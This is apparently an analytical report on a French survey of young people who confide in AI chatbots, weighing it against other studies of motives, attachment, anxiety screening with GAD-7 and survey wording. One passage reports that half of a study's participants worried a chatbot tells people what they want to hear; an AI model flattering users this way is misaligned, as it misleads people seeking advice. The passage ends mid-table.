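Most personal users don't present AI as a replacement for a psychologist. At least 65% ticked neither of the two reasons that mention one. The slides don't show how many people ticked both, so the share who ticked at least one could be from 19% to 35%. That is between 9% and 17% of all the French respondents, which is still a lot of young people who might otherwise have sought professional help.

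A chatbot might make the first step easier for some of those who don't dare. *Young people's perceptions and recommendations for conversational generative artificial intelligence* (Poulsen, Hickie and colleagues, 2026) is based on online workshops with 32 young people in Australia. The participants thought chatbots within youth mental health services could be a gentle way into care for people who hesitate because of stigma, privacy concerns or the imbalance of power between patient and professional. However, they were discussing a tool inside a health service, and ChatGPT does not pass anyone on to a clinic.

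### Motives missing from the list

Respondents could only choose from the answers Ipsos BVA offered. People gave several other motives in interviews and other studies where they could answer in their own words.

One reason people confide in chatbots is that they don't want to burden others. In *Navigating self-injury in a digital world*, adolescents with experience of self-injury described using AI for things they didn't want to bother others with. One said, "You can rant guilt free to a bot because you're not being annoying." In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a study of people who had used chatbots during a mental health crisis, 26% said they did not want to burden another human. A participant in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) feared that friends get tired of someone who is always complaining. Another wished that a bot were not their main way of talking through their feelings.

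In Ipsos BVA's survey, people who have good friends but don't want to burden them probably ticked "easier than talking to a real person". Shy people and people with nobody to talk to could have ticked it too. These three groups would need quite different kinds of help, if they need any.

Teenagers may also want to deal with a problem without their parents. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) describes how companion chatbots appeal to teenagers who still need guidance but want more independence from adults. These teenagers can get an answer at once, without asking permission or telling another person what is wrong.

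The list leaves out the usefulness of the advice too, apart from the item about comparing it with other people's. This is surprising, since Ipsos BVA defined personal use by four questions about getting advice. *Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026) studied 24 adults who used chatbots for emotional support at least once a week. Half were aged 18 to 24, and 18 lived in the United Kingdom. For two weeks the participants wrote a diary entry after each such conversation, then gave an interview. All 24 said they valued useful information that fitted their situation. One had tried a method the chatbot suggested for talking to a partner, and reported that things improved.

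The study also supports the reasons at the top of Ipsos BVA's list. All 24 participants mentioned convenience, and 17 said they felt safer with a chatbot than with a person, because it wouldn't judge them or pass on their secrets. These shares are higher than in the survey, as one would expect from frequent users who had up to 75 minutes to explain themselves.

Nine of the participants never really decided to confide in a chatbot. They used it for other things, and the conversation became personal "accidentally" or almost as a joke. A list of reasons doesn't describe these people well, because it assumes they made a choice. This path is probably common with general-purpose chatbots, and would help explain why 38% of personal users ticked amusement as a reason.

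Companion chatbots seem to attract people for different reasons. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) analyses posts by teenagers about Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters and imitations of celebrities. Emotional support was their main reason for starting to use it. But they were writing about relying on it too much, so their reasons may not be typical of all its young users.

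### Adviser, friend, psychologist

Ipsos BVA also asked the 475 personal users whether they ever regard the AI tools they use as any of five kinds of person. They could answer "yes, totally", "yes, partly" or "no, not at all". The last two columns come from the sponsors' infographic.

| Regard AI as … (%) | Totally | Partly | Yes in total | Yes, daily users | Yes, occasional users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
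| a life adviser | 15 | 49 | 64 | 82 | 57 |
| a confidant | 16 | 45 | 61 | 81 | 47 |
| a friend | 15 | 39 | 54 | 77 | 36 |
| a psychologist | 14 | 32 | 46 | 70 | 31 |
| a lover | 8 | 12 | 20 | 33 | 14 |

Most of the yes answers are only "partly." The question asks whether respondents *ever* see AI as a friend, so a student who once thanked ChatGPT for a kind reply could answer "partly." Only about one in seven personal users totally regards AI as a friend, or 7% of all the French respondents. The word translated here as "psychologist" is *psy*, a colloquial term for psychologists, psychiatrists and therapists.

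The 20% who see AI as a lover amount to 95 people, 38 of whom answered "totally". Some may use companion chatbots, while others may have answered as a joke or clicked "yes" all the way down the list.

Respondents may have said yes rather readily, since 43% said yes to "other", the sixth answer Ipsos BVA offered. Many of their typed explanations describe an ordinary tool, such as a robot, a smarter dictionary, a private tutor or "an inanimate assistant". A few are more personal. One respondent called AI a father figure, and another described it as a person outside their life who understands them.

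Daily users are much more likely than occasional users to see AI as a friend (more than three quarters, compared with 36%) or as a *psy* (70%, compared with 31%). Talking to a chatbot every day may make it feel like a friend, but people who already see it as one also have more reason to talk to it every day. Each person answered the survey only once, so the results can't separate these two explanations.

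When teenagers discuss AI among themselves, they often write about practical uses. Zhu (2026), in *AI Is Turning Too Human*, used a language model to sort 11,083 posts about AI written on the Reddit forum r/teenagers between January 2023 and July 2026. The largest theme, with 37% of the posts, was everyday and social use, such as asking for advice or improving a message. Companionship was a separate theme, and the odds that a post belonged to it fell by about 13% a year. But people who post on a public forum are not a representative sample, and teenagers who depend on a chatbot may not say so there.

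Some of the posts Zhu quotes do describe a close bond. One teenager told AI things they kept from everyone else, and asked, "Why does a robot understand me more than my friends and family?" Another turned to ChatGPT and Gemini repeatedly and felt appreciated by them, but concluded that it was "just artificial connection".

### What they believe AI can do

Ipsos BVA asked all 1,000 French respondents whether they agreed with seven statements about AI. The table shows the share who agreed totally or somewhat. The last column covers everyone who didn't report personal use, including those who don't use AI at all.

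| Agree that AI … (%) | All French respondents | Personal users | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| can help people feel better | 51 | 73 | 31 |
| can give people more self-confidence | 50 | 68 | 34 |
| can be endearing (*attachante*) | 41 | 57 | 27 |
| is more intelligent than humans | 39 | 49 | 31 |
| gives better advice than humans | 34 | 51 | 18 |
| can understand human emotions | 32 | 50 | 16 |
| is never wrong | 21 | 30 | 13 |

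Only 4% to 10% of people agree totally with each statement. The first three are merely about what AI *can* do, so they are easy to accept. But 30% of the people who ask chatbots for personal advice agree with the last, that AI never makes mistakes, which is more worrying because chatbots do make them.

The participants in the study by Volpato and colleagues were warier. Most said they didn't fully trust the answers and relied on their own judgement, and half worried that the chatbot tells people what they want to hear. They were all adults, and 19 of the 24 were educated to bachelor's or master's level, so we can't infer from their answers how a 13-year-old judges advice from ChatGPT.

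When asked directly about advice on personal life, 69% of French respondents said they trust AI at least partly to give effective and reliable advice, but only 18% trust it totally. In a chapter title of the published report, Ipsos BVA wrote of "a very high level of trust" in AI's ability to handle personal problems, while the sponsors used the heading "limited trust" in their infographic and wrote that 80% of young people don't totally trust AI. Both descriptions are defensible, depending on whether one counts partial trust as trust.

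### How attached they are

The same chapter title refers to "a strong emotional attachment to AI tools" (*un attachement affectif fort*). The results on roles and beliefs give limited support for this, since people can regard AI as an adviser, or agree that it can be endearing, without being attached to it themselves.

Attachment usually shows when people are separated from what they are attached to. Ipsos BVA asked about this too, by inviting the 859 French AI users to imagine that AI no longer existed tomorrow. Each chose one answer:

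- It would make almost no difference to them: 29%
- It would bother them a little, but they would soon get used to it: 42%
- They would be really disappointed, because many things would be less easy: 22%
- They would be stressed or lost, because they rely on AI a lot every day: 5%
- They would feel lonelier, because they often talk to AI when they are not well: 2%

So 71% expect little or no effect, and 29% expect a real one. Most of that 29% would miss the convenience. A pupil who relies on ChatGPT for essays would naturally choose the third answer, and might well choose the fourth.

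Among personal users, 42% expect that being without AI would have a real effect on them, compared with 29% of all AI users. These figures imply about 13% among the other AI users, so personal users are about three times as likely to expect to miss AI. Most personal users still expect to manage easily without it.

The 2% who would feel lonelier are about 17 people. This probably understates emotional attachment, because someone who would feel both disappointed and lonely had to choose one answer. Adding those who would be stressed or lost gives about 60 people, or 6% of all the French respondents, although some of them may be worried about homework. A similar share, 7%, totally regard AI as a friend. Between 2% and 7% of young people in France therefore seem to be strongly attached to AI. "Strong emotional attachment" is a poor description of the whole age group, and even of most personal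 users. But in a population of about 12 million, 2% is still about 240,000 people.

According to CRÉDOC, a French institute that studies living conditions, 40% of people who use AI for emotional or social purposes feel alone always or often, compared with 18% of the rest of the population. These figures measure how lonely people already are, whereas the 2% is about whether losing AI would make users lonelier.

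In interviews, some users describe becoming attached to a chatbot. Eleven of the 24 participants in the study by Volpato and colleagues reported both a growing habit and a feeling of closeness. One called the chatbot a friend, maybe a best friend, but noted that it has no face, body or real emotions. Some users in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* felt guilty about leaving their companion chatbot or pursuing relationships offline.

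Embarrassment may keep some of this out of surveys. Of the 24 participants in Volpato and colleagues' study, 13 had faced disapproval or conflict over their use of chatbots, or sensed a stigma. One felt stupid talking to a robot about feelings and would have been ashamed if others had seen it. A 14-year-old who feels the same way may be reluctant to tick the box about feeling lonelier without AI.

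## Are anxious young people more likely to confide in AI?

In France, 68% of respondents with a suspected anxiety disorder reported personal use, compared with about 40% of the others. Anxiety and personal use both rise with age, but age explains only a small part of this gap. The survey can't show whether anxiety leads young people to chatbots or chatbots make them more anxious. The few studies that followed the same people over time suggest, on balance, that distress comes first, but their results are mixed.

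### How the anxiety test works

Generalised anxiety disorder, which GAD-7 screens for, is a condition in which someone worries persistently about many things and struggles to stop. Spitzer, Kroenke and colleagues (2006), in *A Brief Measure for Assessing Generalized Anxiety Disorder*, introduced the test for American primary care. It asks how often each of seven problems has bothered a person over the last two weeks. "Not at all" scores 0, "several days" 1, "more than half the days" 2 and "nearly every day" 3. Léa, an invented 17-year-old with exams coming up, might answer like this:

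| Problem | Léa's answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling nervous or on edge | More than half the days | 2 |
| Being unable to stop worrying | Several days | 1 |
| Worrying too much about various things | More than half the days | 2 |
| Having trouble relaxing | Nearly every day | 3 |
| Being too restless to sit still | Several days | 1 |
| Getting annoyed easily | More than half the days | 2 |
| Fearing that something awful might happen | Not at all | 0 |
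| Total | | 11 |

Mild anxiety starts at a score of 5, moderate at 10 and severe at 15. Léa's anxiety is moderate, and Ipsos BVA would count her as having a suspected anxiety disorder because she scored at least 10. If she had had trouble relaxing on "several days" instead, she would have scored 9, which is mild. The test doesn't cover what causes the symptoms, so her score can't show whether they will end with her exams. For a diagnosis, her symptoms would have to last at least six months.

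Spitzer and colleagues checked the test against telephone interviews with 965 patients. The interviewers, who didn't know the patients' scores, found the disorder in 73 of them. A cutoff of 10 caught 89% of those 73 (the test's sensitivity) and correctly cleared 82% of the other 892 (its specificity). It therefore flagged about 65 patients who had the disorder and about 160 who didn't, so only 29% of the patients who scored 10 or more had it. In all, the test flagged 23% of the patients, three times as many as the interviewers did. Any imperfect screening test for an uncommon condition produces many false alarms, because most people who take it don't have the condition and even a small error rate among them affects many people.

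People who get a false alarm may still be struggling. In the same study, patients with higher scores coped less well with work and social life, and two thirds of those who scored 10 or more had had symptoms for at least six months.

These patients were 47 years old on average, and the test seems to work less well in young people. Ip, Suen and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing anxiety among adolescents in Hong Kong*, compared it with interviews of 3,261 people aged 15 to 24. A cutoff of 10 correctly identified only 63% of those with the disorder and 88% of those without it. The interviewers found the disorder in 1.6% of the sample, so about 7% of those who scored 10 or more had it. Ip and colleagues thought the strict interview criteria might have missed some cases. They recommended a cutoff of 7 for young people and advised against using the test for diagnosis.

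Researchers have not settled on the best cutoff for adolescents. In Nepal, *Translation, cultural adaptation and validation of Patient Health Questionnaire* also arrived at 7, and about 41% of those flagged at that cutoff had the disorder. *Psychometric Properties and Validation of the General Anxiety Disorder 7-Item Scale*, a study of adolescents with lasting symptoms after concussion, cites a cutoff of 11 from earlier research. *Validation of Generalized Anxiety Disorder 6 (GAD-6)* (Todorović, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) tested the questionnaire on 284 adolescents in Lorraine, in eastern France, and produced a modified version with six questions.

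Ipsos BVA slightly reworded the items to suit the respondents' age. Without the questionnaire, outsiders can't judge whether an 11-year-old would understand the new wording, or whether the accuracy figures for the original still apply.

### How many respondents the test flagged

The test flagged 28% of respondents in France, 30% in Germany, 33% in Ireland and 34% in Sweden. The difference between France and Germany could easily be due to chance, but the other two countries are probably higher than France. In France, the shares were 32% for girls and young women and 24% for boys and young men. The differences by age are much larger:

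| Age (France) | Suspected anxiety disorder (%) | Say they feel well (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 11–12 | 13 | 98 |
| 13–14 | 15 | 94 |
| 15–16 | 18 | 87 |
| 17–18 | 34 | 85 |
| 19–20 | 34 | 74 |
| 21–22 | 42 | 71 |
| 23–25 | 45 | 73 |

In Hong Kong, the average anxiety score also rose with age, but only slightly, from 4.4 at ages 15 to 17 to 5.0 at ages 22 to 24. If younger respondents had less privacy, that may explain some of the steeper rise in France.

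The sponsors also published a much higher figure, writing in their infographic that two thirds of young people in France "show signs of anxiety disorders". An Ipsos BVA slide describes 65% as affected by them. This figure includes everyone who scored 5 or more. More than half of them, 37% of all French respondents, had only mild anxiety. Someone who felt nervous, worried, tense, restless and irritable on several days in two weeks would score 5. In Spitzer and colleagues' study, patients *without* the disorder scored 4.9 on average. A threshold of 5 therefore separates people who worry slightly more than usual from people who worry slightly less. The figures of 67% for Germany and 69% for Sweden and Ireland have the same problem.

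Even 28% is probably well above the share who have the disorder. If the test worked as well in France as it did in the American clinics, a true share of 14% would produce this result, since 0.89 × 14 + 0.18 × 86 is about 28. The accuracy figures from Hong Kong would imply a true share of 32%, but that is hard to believe because interviewers there found the disorder in fewer than 2 young people in 100. More likely, the test gives false alarms more often in the French sample than it did in Hong Kong.

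Roughly 35% of the French respondents aged 15 to 25 scored 10 or more on the GAD-7, a high share compared with other groups. In an older study of the general population, *Validation and standardization of the Generalized Anxiety Disorder Screener (GAD-7)*, about 5% did. In Hong Kong, the share was about one in eight, estimated from the accuracy figures. Young people in France may be more anxious than these groups were, or anxious people may have been more willing to take part in the survey.

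Most French respondents (84%) said they had been feeling well lately in their everyday lives, with 28% answering "very well" and 56% "fairly well". This is compatible with their anxiety scores, since people who feel "fairly well" can still have some worries. In their infographic, however, the sponsors present the two results as a contradiction, writing that young people say they are fine "except when their anxiety is really measured".

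About three in five French respondents with a suspected anxiety disorder, meaning a score of 10 or more on the test, said they felt well. Among everyone who said they felt well, 20% scored that high, compared with 70% of those who said they didn't. The first group is so much larger that it still contains about 168 of the roughly 280 high scorers. Some of these 168 may be hiding their distress or have got used to it, and others probably don't have a disorder. Older respondents did worse on both the test and the question about how they felt.

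### Personal use among anxious respondents

Ipsos BVA gives the rate of personal use for French respondents who scored 10 or more ("anxious respondents" from here on), which is 68%, but not for the rest. The rate for the rest follows from the overall figure of 48%. Anxious respondents make up 28% of the sample and the others 72%, so if *x* is the rate among the others,

0.28 × 68 + 0.72 × *x* = 48

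and *x* is about 40%. With groups of about 280 and 720 people, a gap of 7 points would already be unlikely to arise by chance, and this one is 28 points.

Anxious respondents are also more likely to use AI at all (93%, against about 83% of the others), but this explains little of the difference in how many confide in it. Among AI users, about 73% of anxious respondents and 48% of the others ask for personal advice.

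The link is weaker between personal use and how respondents say they feel. Personal use is 57% among those who say they don't feel well and about 46% among those who say they do. This 11-point difference is more than chance would usually produce, but it is less than half the gap between anxious respondents and the rest.

Some of the stronger link with GAD-7 is built into the questions. Two of the four uses counted as personal are asking for advice when stressed and asking for advice when feeling low. A teenager who is rarely stressed has few occasions to do the first, however much they like chatbots. Anxious respondents also reported more uses of AI of every kind, averaging 8.8 of the 16 listed, compared with about 6.6 for the others. They may use AI more, but some people also tend to say yes to whatever a questionnaire offers, which would raise both their anxiety score and their number of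 uses.

### Does AI come first for anxious young people?

Ipsos BVA writes on one slide that young people with generalised anxiety already find AI the easiest of all to talk to. In the infographic, CNIL and Groupe VYV go further and write that the most anxious find it easier to talk about their problems with an AI than with people close to them or with professionals. The figures behind these claims are for France:

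| Easy to talk to about problems (%) | Score of 0–9 | Score of 10 or more | Currently seeing a psychologist or psychiatrist |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI tools | 49 | 58 | 62 |
| Friends | 74 | 55 | 74 |
| A psychologist | 35 | 42 | 74 |
| A health professional, such as a family doctor | 54 | 38 | 68 |
| Brothers and sisters | 53 | 37 | 56 |
| Other adults they trust | 52 | 37 | 51 |
| Parents | 71 | 36 | 53 |
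| Teachers | 31 | 18 | 31 |

Among anxious respondents, the share who find AI easy to talk to is 3 points higher than the share who say the same of friends, a difference of about 8 people out of 280. The same people rated both, so the usual margin for comparing two groups doesn't apply. A 3-point lead would be statistically significant only if fewer than about 7% of them rated AI and friends differently, which is very unlikely given that more than 40% don't find AI easy to talk to and a similar share don't find friends easy to talk to. The data support a tie between AI and friends. Anxious respondents do find AI easier to talk to than parents, siblings and professionals, who are all at least 16 points behind.

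AI ranks high among anxious respondents mostly because they find it harder to talk to people. The share who find it easy to talk to AI about their problems is 9 percentage points higher than among other respondents, but the share is 19 points lower for friends and 35 points lower for parents. Only 36% find it easy to talk to their parents, about half the share among the others.

Among those who currently see a psychologist or psychiatrist, 74% find it easy to talk to friends, 74% to psychologists, 68% to health professionals and 62% to AI. They find AI easy to talk to at least as often as anxious respondents do, but they are much more comfortable with people. Treatment may have made talking easier for them, or those who already found it easy may have been more willing to seek treatment. They don't seem to see AI and professional help as alternatives. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental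 Health Among US Adolescents* (2026), an American survey, similarly found that young people who had recently spoken to a physician about their mental health had almost twice the odds of asking a chatbot for mental health advice.

### How much of the link is due to age

Anxiety and personal use are both much more common among older respondents, and both jump at 17 to 18. Because anxious respondents are older on average, they would report more personal use even if the two were unrelated among people of the same age.

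One can estimate the size of this effect from the published age tables. The estimate assumes 100 young people at each year of age from 11 to 25, or 1,500 in all, and assumes that anxious people are exactly as likely as others in their age group to ask AI for personal advice. Of the 200 aged 11 or 12, 13% (26 people) would be anxious, and 35% of those (9 people) would ask AI for personal advice. Of the 300 aged 23 to 25, 135 would be anxious, and 82 of those would ask for such advice. Across all seven age groups, about 52% of the 447 anxious people would ask AI for personal advice, compared with about 47% of the 1,053 others.

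Age alone would therefore produce a gap of about 5 points, compared with 28 in the survey. Anxious respondents also find their parents harder to talk to, by 35 points, and by the same method age would account for about 10 of those. These estimates are rough because they rely on the published age groups and leave out everything else that differs between anxious and other respondents.

Other shared causes are harder to rule out. Bullying, for example, may make a pupil anxious and also lead them to ask a chatbot for advice. Loneliness could work in a similar way. A study of 39,761 Ontario pupils by Bonnesen, Vaillancourt and colleagues gives some idea of how much such factors matter. The University of Ottawa's *uOttawa study finds AI use for emotional support may signal youth distress* reports that 57.7% of pupils who turned to AI for emotional support or relationship advice had serious emotional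 problems, almost twice the 29.2% among the rest. (Calculated the same way, the French figures are about 40% of personal users with a suspected anxiety disorder and 17% of the others.) After the researchers adjusted for demographics, loneliness, pupils' sense of mattering to others and their use of AI for schoolwork, serious emotional problems were only 26% more common among the Canadian pupils who used AI this way.

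So most of the Canadian difference is associated with these other factors, but this doesn't make it spurious. If emotional problems make pupils lonely, and lonely pupils turn to chatbots, adjusting for loneliness would remove part of the effect that the researchers wanted to measure.

To separate these explanations for France, Ipsos BVA would need to publish personal use by anxiety score within each age group, and ideally by sex and occupation too. If 23-year-olds with high and low scores used AI equally often for personal advice, age would be the better explanation. A table of anxiety by frequency of use would show whether daily users are more anxious than occasional ones. The same tables for Germany, Sweden and Ireland would also help, since the published report links anxiety to personal use only in France. Still, no table from this survey could show whether the anxiety or the AI use came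 first.

### Which comes first

The reasons French personal users gave are more consistent with anxiety leading to use. Among anxious users, 39% wanted to understand their emotions, compared with 21% of the others, and 43% wanted to talk about things they don't tell anyone, compared with 31%. Anxious users were also about twice as likely to say that a psychologist costs too much (27% against 14%) or that they don't dare see one (22% against 12%).

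Among anxious French AI users, 44% expect that losing AI would have a real effect on their lives, about twice the share among other users. The anxious users may have come to depend on AI, or they may be quicker to expect trouble from any change.

Researchers can learn more by questioning the same people repeatedly, but a review by Nagata, Hur and colleagues (2026), *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, found such evidence "especially limited" for adolescents. One study they describe questioned 3,843 adolescents in China twice. Those who were anxious or depressed the first time were more likely to be dependent on AI later, partly because they used it to escape from their feelings and to find company. Dependence on AI did not predict worse mental health later. Nagata and colleagues concluded that distress more consistently comes before heavier AI use than after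 it. But being dependent on AI is narrower and more serious than having asked it for advice when stressed.

Among adults, there is some evidence that loneliness predicts later chatbot use, and some that chatbot use predicts later loneliness. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 people in four countries for a year. They questioned them four times, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, people who used chatbots more for company later became lonelier. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use didn't significantly reduce their sense of connection. Folk and Dunn call their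 analysis exploratory, and the answer changed with the measure, so neither direction is well established.

A smaller study, *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026), questioned 114 adults a year after they had taken part in an experiment on emotional conversations with AI. Neither their earlier mental health nor their loneliness reliably predicted problematic use, meaning use that people find hard to control and that interferes with their lives. Their earlier motives, including the wish to escape from stress, did predict it. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of mental health. But it suggests that two equally anxious people may fare differently, depending on what they want from the chatbot.

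The reverse effect, of AI use lowering well-being, looks small even among users of a companion chatbot, where one might expect it to be strongest. For *Living with AI Companions* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. How intensively people used the service at the start had no direct link with their later well-being, once the researchers accounted for their earlier well-being. There was a small indirect link, because heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and those who were still heavy users at the second survey felt worse and spent less time with other people. But the researchers measured this later use and well-being at the same time, so people who had grown unhappy during the year may have turned to the chatbot more.

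## How do these figures compare with other surveys?

In other surveys, the share of young people who take personal matters to AI ranges from 12% to more than half. Much of the spread comes from how the questions are worded. A teenager who has asked a chatbot for advice when stressed can truthfully deny getting "emotional support" from one. The best-supported estimate is that roughly 10% to 25% of young people take personal matters to AI at least once a week, well below the 48% for which the CNIL and Groupe VYV survey is known.

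### The surveys side by side

The French institute CRÉDOC did its fieldwork in January 2026, the same month as Ipsos BVA. Hoibian's *L'IA émotionnelle, un ami qui vous veut du bien ?* (2026) describes CRÉDOC's results on emotional relationships with AI. Le Cercle des économistes' *Non-assistance à jeunesse en danger* (2026), a study of how young people in France see their future, dates from the same month and includes a question on emotional support. Ipsos BVA also carried out the student survey in IÉSEG's *Santé mentale des étudiants*, half a year earlier.

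The United States has the most surveys of teenagers. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) presents one by the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan research institute. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) includes people up to age 21. Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety online, includes children as young as 9 in *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026). The Jed Foundation, a suicide prevention charity that works with schools, published *New JED Research Shows Link Between Teens' AI Use, Suicidal Thoughts* (2026).

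*Le rôle des services virtuels et de l'IA dans les soins* (Abbott, Kalenteridis and colleagues, 2026) reports a Canadian poll for the national mental health commission. The insurer AXA gives a worldwide figure in *5 choses à connaître sur la santé mentale en 2026* (2026).

| Survey | Place and date | Respondents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos BVA for CNIL and Groupe VYV | France, January 2026 | 1,000 aged 11–25, online quota sample | Do you use AI to get advice when stressed, when sad or angry, on problems with people close to you, or on conflicts? | 48% |
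| Hoibian, CRÉDOC | France, January 2026 | 3,000 aged 15 and over, online quota sample | Use of AI as psychological support, friend or lover | 22% at 15–24, 23% under 40 |
| Le Cercle des économistes | France, January 2026 | 5,000 aged 15–29, online quota sample | Is AI useful for finding emotional support? | 43% |
| IÉSEG | France, June–July 2025 | 2,000 students, quota sample | Do you, or would you, turn to AI for help? | 58% |
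| McClain and colleagues | United States, September–October 2025 | 1,458 aged 13–17, recruited through parents on a standing panel | Have you ever used chatbots to get emotional support or advice? | 12% |
| RAND | United States, November 2025 | 1,009 aged 12–21, nationally representative panel | Have you used chatbots for advice or help when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed? | 19% |
| Common Sense Media | United States, March 2026 | 1,204 aged 9–17 | How often do you use AI for discussing your feelings or personal problems? | 37% of AI users, 32% of all |
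| The Jed Foundation | United States, October 2025–April 2026 | More than 5,500 pupils in 21 schools and districts | Use of AI when feeling sad, stressed, lonely or overwhelmed | More than half |
| Abbott and colleagues | Canada, February 2026 | 3,519 aged 16 and over, online | In the past 12 months, have you used AI tools to get mental health advice or support? | 14%, about 25% at 16–24 |
| AXA | Worldwide, 2026 | No details in the summary | Use of AI to find advice and information on mental health | 63% |

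The German, Swedish and Irish results have no counterpart in the table, so the table is a better check on the French figure than on the other three. AXA's 63% is the highest figure but the least informative, because it has no stated age range and covers requests for information as well as advice. It could include someone who once asked ChatGPT to list the symptoms of burnout.

### Two French surveys that seem to disagree

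According to Ipsos BVA, 48% of French people aged 11 to 25 use AI for personal advice. According to CRÉDOC, AI is a source of psychological support, a friend or a lover for 22% of those aged 15 to 24. Both organisations surveyed online quota samples in France in the same month, so growth in AI use can't explain the difference, and the type of sample probably explains little of it. The difference is larger when the same ages are compared, because Ipsos BVA's figures by age imply that about 52% of 15- to 24-year-olds use AI for personal advice.

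The results are still compatible, as we can see by identifying the people in Ipsos BVA's sample who would also have said yes to CRÉDOC. Ipsos BVA asked its 475 French personal users whether they ever regard AI as a friend, a *psy* or a lover, and they could answer "totally" or "partly".

- Counting only "totally", about 71 people see AI as a friend, 67 as a *psy* and 38 as a lover. Some people may have chosen more than one of these, so the number who chose at least one is between 71 and 176, or 7% to 18% of all the French respondents.
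- Counting "partly" as well, 257 people see AI as a friend, so at least 26% of all the French respondents see it as one of the three.

CRÉDOC's 22% lies between these two results, as we would expect if some of the people who answered "partly" in the Ipsos BVA survey would say yes to a plainer question and others would say no.

Ipsos BVA and CRÉDOC could report different figures for the same young people without either being wrong. In an invented example, Hugo asks ChatGPT how to tell his flatmate Inès that she is late with the rent. Inès talks to it most nights when she can't sleep, and thinks of it as a friend. Ipsos BVA would count both of them, because both ask for advice about a personal problem, but CRÉDOC would count only Inès. If 100 young people included 26 like Hugo and 22 like Inès, Ipsos BVA would find 48% and CRÉDOC 22%.

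### Emotional support, or just a problem

Pew and Common Sense Media reached similarly contradictory results in the United States. Pew's figure for 13- to 17-year-olds is 12%. Common Sense Media doesn't publish a figure for that age group, but its results can be used to estimate one. Among the AI users it questioned, 39% of those aged 13 to 15 and 48% of those aged 16 or 17 discuss feelings or personal problems with AI. About nine in ten people at these ages use AI, so the shares of all people in the two groups are 35% and 44%, or about 39% for ages 13 to 17 combined. This is more than three times Pew's figure. It is close to the French figure for the same ages, which is about 42% based on Ipsos BVA's age table.

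"Emotional support" suggests someone in need of comfort, whereas almost every teenager has personal problems. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) quotes a 15-year-old in Texas who was so afraid of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT, "Will I be OK?" He would count as a personal user in France because he turned to AI when stressed, but he might well decide that this wasn't emotional support when answering Pew's question.

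The two American surveys also differ in other ways. Common Sense Media asked how often children do this and offered "less than once a month" as an answer, so its total includes children who have done it only once or twice. In France, too, a question about frequency produced a higher total than a list of uses. Common Sense Media's definition of AI also included search summaries and writing assistants, while Pew asked only about chatbots. Common Sense Media did its fieldwork almost six months after Pew.

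Surveys that frame the subject as mental health give results between Pew's and Common Sense Media's. RAND found 19% in the United States, and Abbott and colleagues found 25% of men and 26% of women aged 16 to 24 in Canada. In England and Wales, the Youth Endowment Fund, a charity that works to prevent youth violence, reported in December 2025 that a quarter of 13- to 17-year-olds had used a chatbot for mental health support in the past year. A Rithm Project survey, cited in Hopelab's *Six Reasons Young People Told Us They Go to AI* (2026), asked about "personal and relational support" and found 18% among American teenagers.

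Wording doesn't explain the whole difference. RAND's question is very close to two of Ipsos BVA's four items, advice when stressed and advice when sad or angry. In France, 35% said yes to the first and 32% to the second, so at least 35% said yes to one or both. RAND covered both in a single question, and 19% said yes. The French sample includes people up to 25, but leaving out the oldest would lower the French figures by only a point or two, so about 15 points remain unexplained. American teenagers don't seem to be more reserved than French ones, judging by the 39% from Common Sense Media. Ipsos BVA's list of 16 uses may have encouraged people to say yes, or its panel may contain keener AI users than RAND's.

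The word "companion" causes the most confusion. In July 2025, Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* put the figure at 72% of 13- to 17-year-olds. CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions* adds that 52% used them at least a few times a month and 13% every day. But in Pew's survey a few months later, only 64% of teenagers said they used any AI chatbot. Since companion chatbots are only one kind of AI chatbot, many of Common Sense Media's respondents must have counted something else as a companion, unless the two samples were very different.

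Michael Robb, who heads research at Common Sense Media, also told Education Week (2025) that some teenagers might have confused companions with tools such as ChatGPT. The questionnaire defined companions and excluded tools that only answer questions. But the definition Robb showed in a presentation included chatting about one's day and talking through feelings, and people do both with ChatGPT. A teenager who used ChatGPT in these ways could reasonably have answered yes.

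### Opinions and intentions

Two of the French figures don't measure use. Le Cercle des économistes asked whether AI is useful for finding emotional support, and 43% agreed. People can think so without having tried it. In Ipsos BVA's survey, 31% of the respondents who did not report personal use agreed that AI can help people feel better. Yet Le Cercle des économistes presents its 43% as evidence that AI acts as a coach or even a confidant for young people, and fills a gap in their relationships.

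IÉSEG's 58% combines students who turn to AI for help with those who *would* turn to it. Ipsos BVA later found personal use of 55% among students, but this doesn't confirm IÉSEG's figure. Some of the 58% had never turned to AI for help, and many of the 55% had asked it about an argument or a stressful week without thinking of that as seeking help.

The figures for AI are much lower when surveys ask about preference. When Common Sense Media asked American children whom they would talk to *first* about their feelings or personal problems, 56% chose a trusted adult, 32% a friend and only 5% an AI chatbot. Even among those who rated their lives at 6 out of 10 or lower, only 16% would go to a chatbot first. In France, by comparison, 51% find it easy to talk to AI about their problems. These results are compatible, since a child can find it easy to talk to a chatbot and still go to their mother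 first.

### Ever, monthly or weekly

The surveys' time frames also differ. The Canadian question covers the past 12 months, while most of the others cover any use at all. This probably matters less than it would for an older habit, because few people used chatbots before 2023 and use has grown since. How often people use chatbots this way makes a much bigger difference. The table gives the available figures as shares of everyone questioned, including those who don't use AI.

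| At least … (% of all respondents) | France, 11–25: personal or intimate life, advice | United States, 9–17: feelings or personal problems | United States, 12–21: advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed |
|---|---|---|---|
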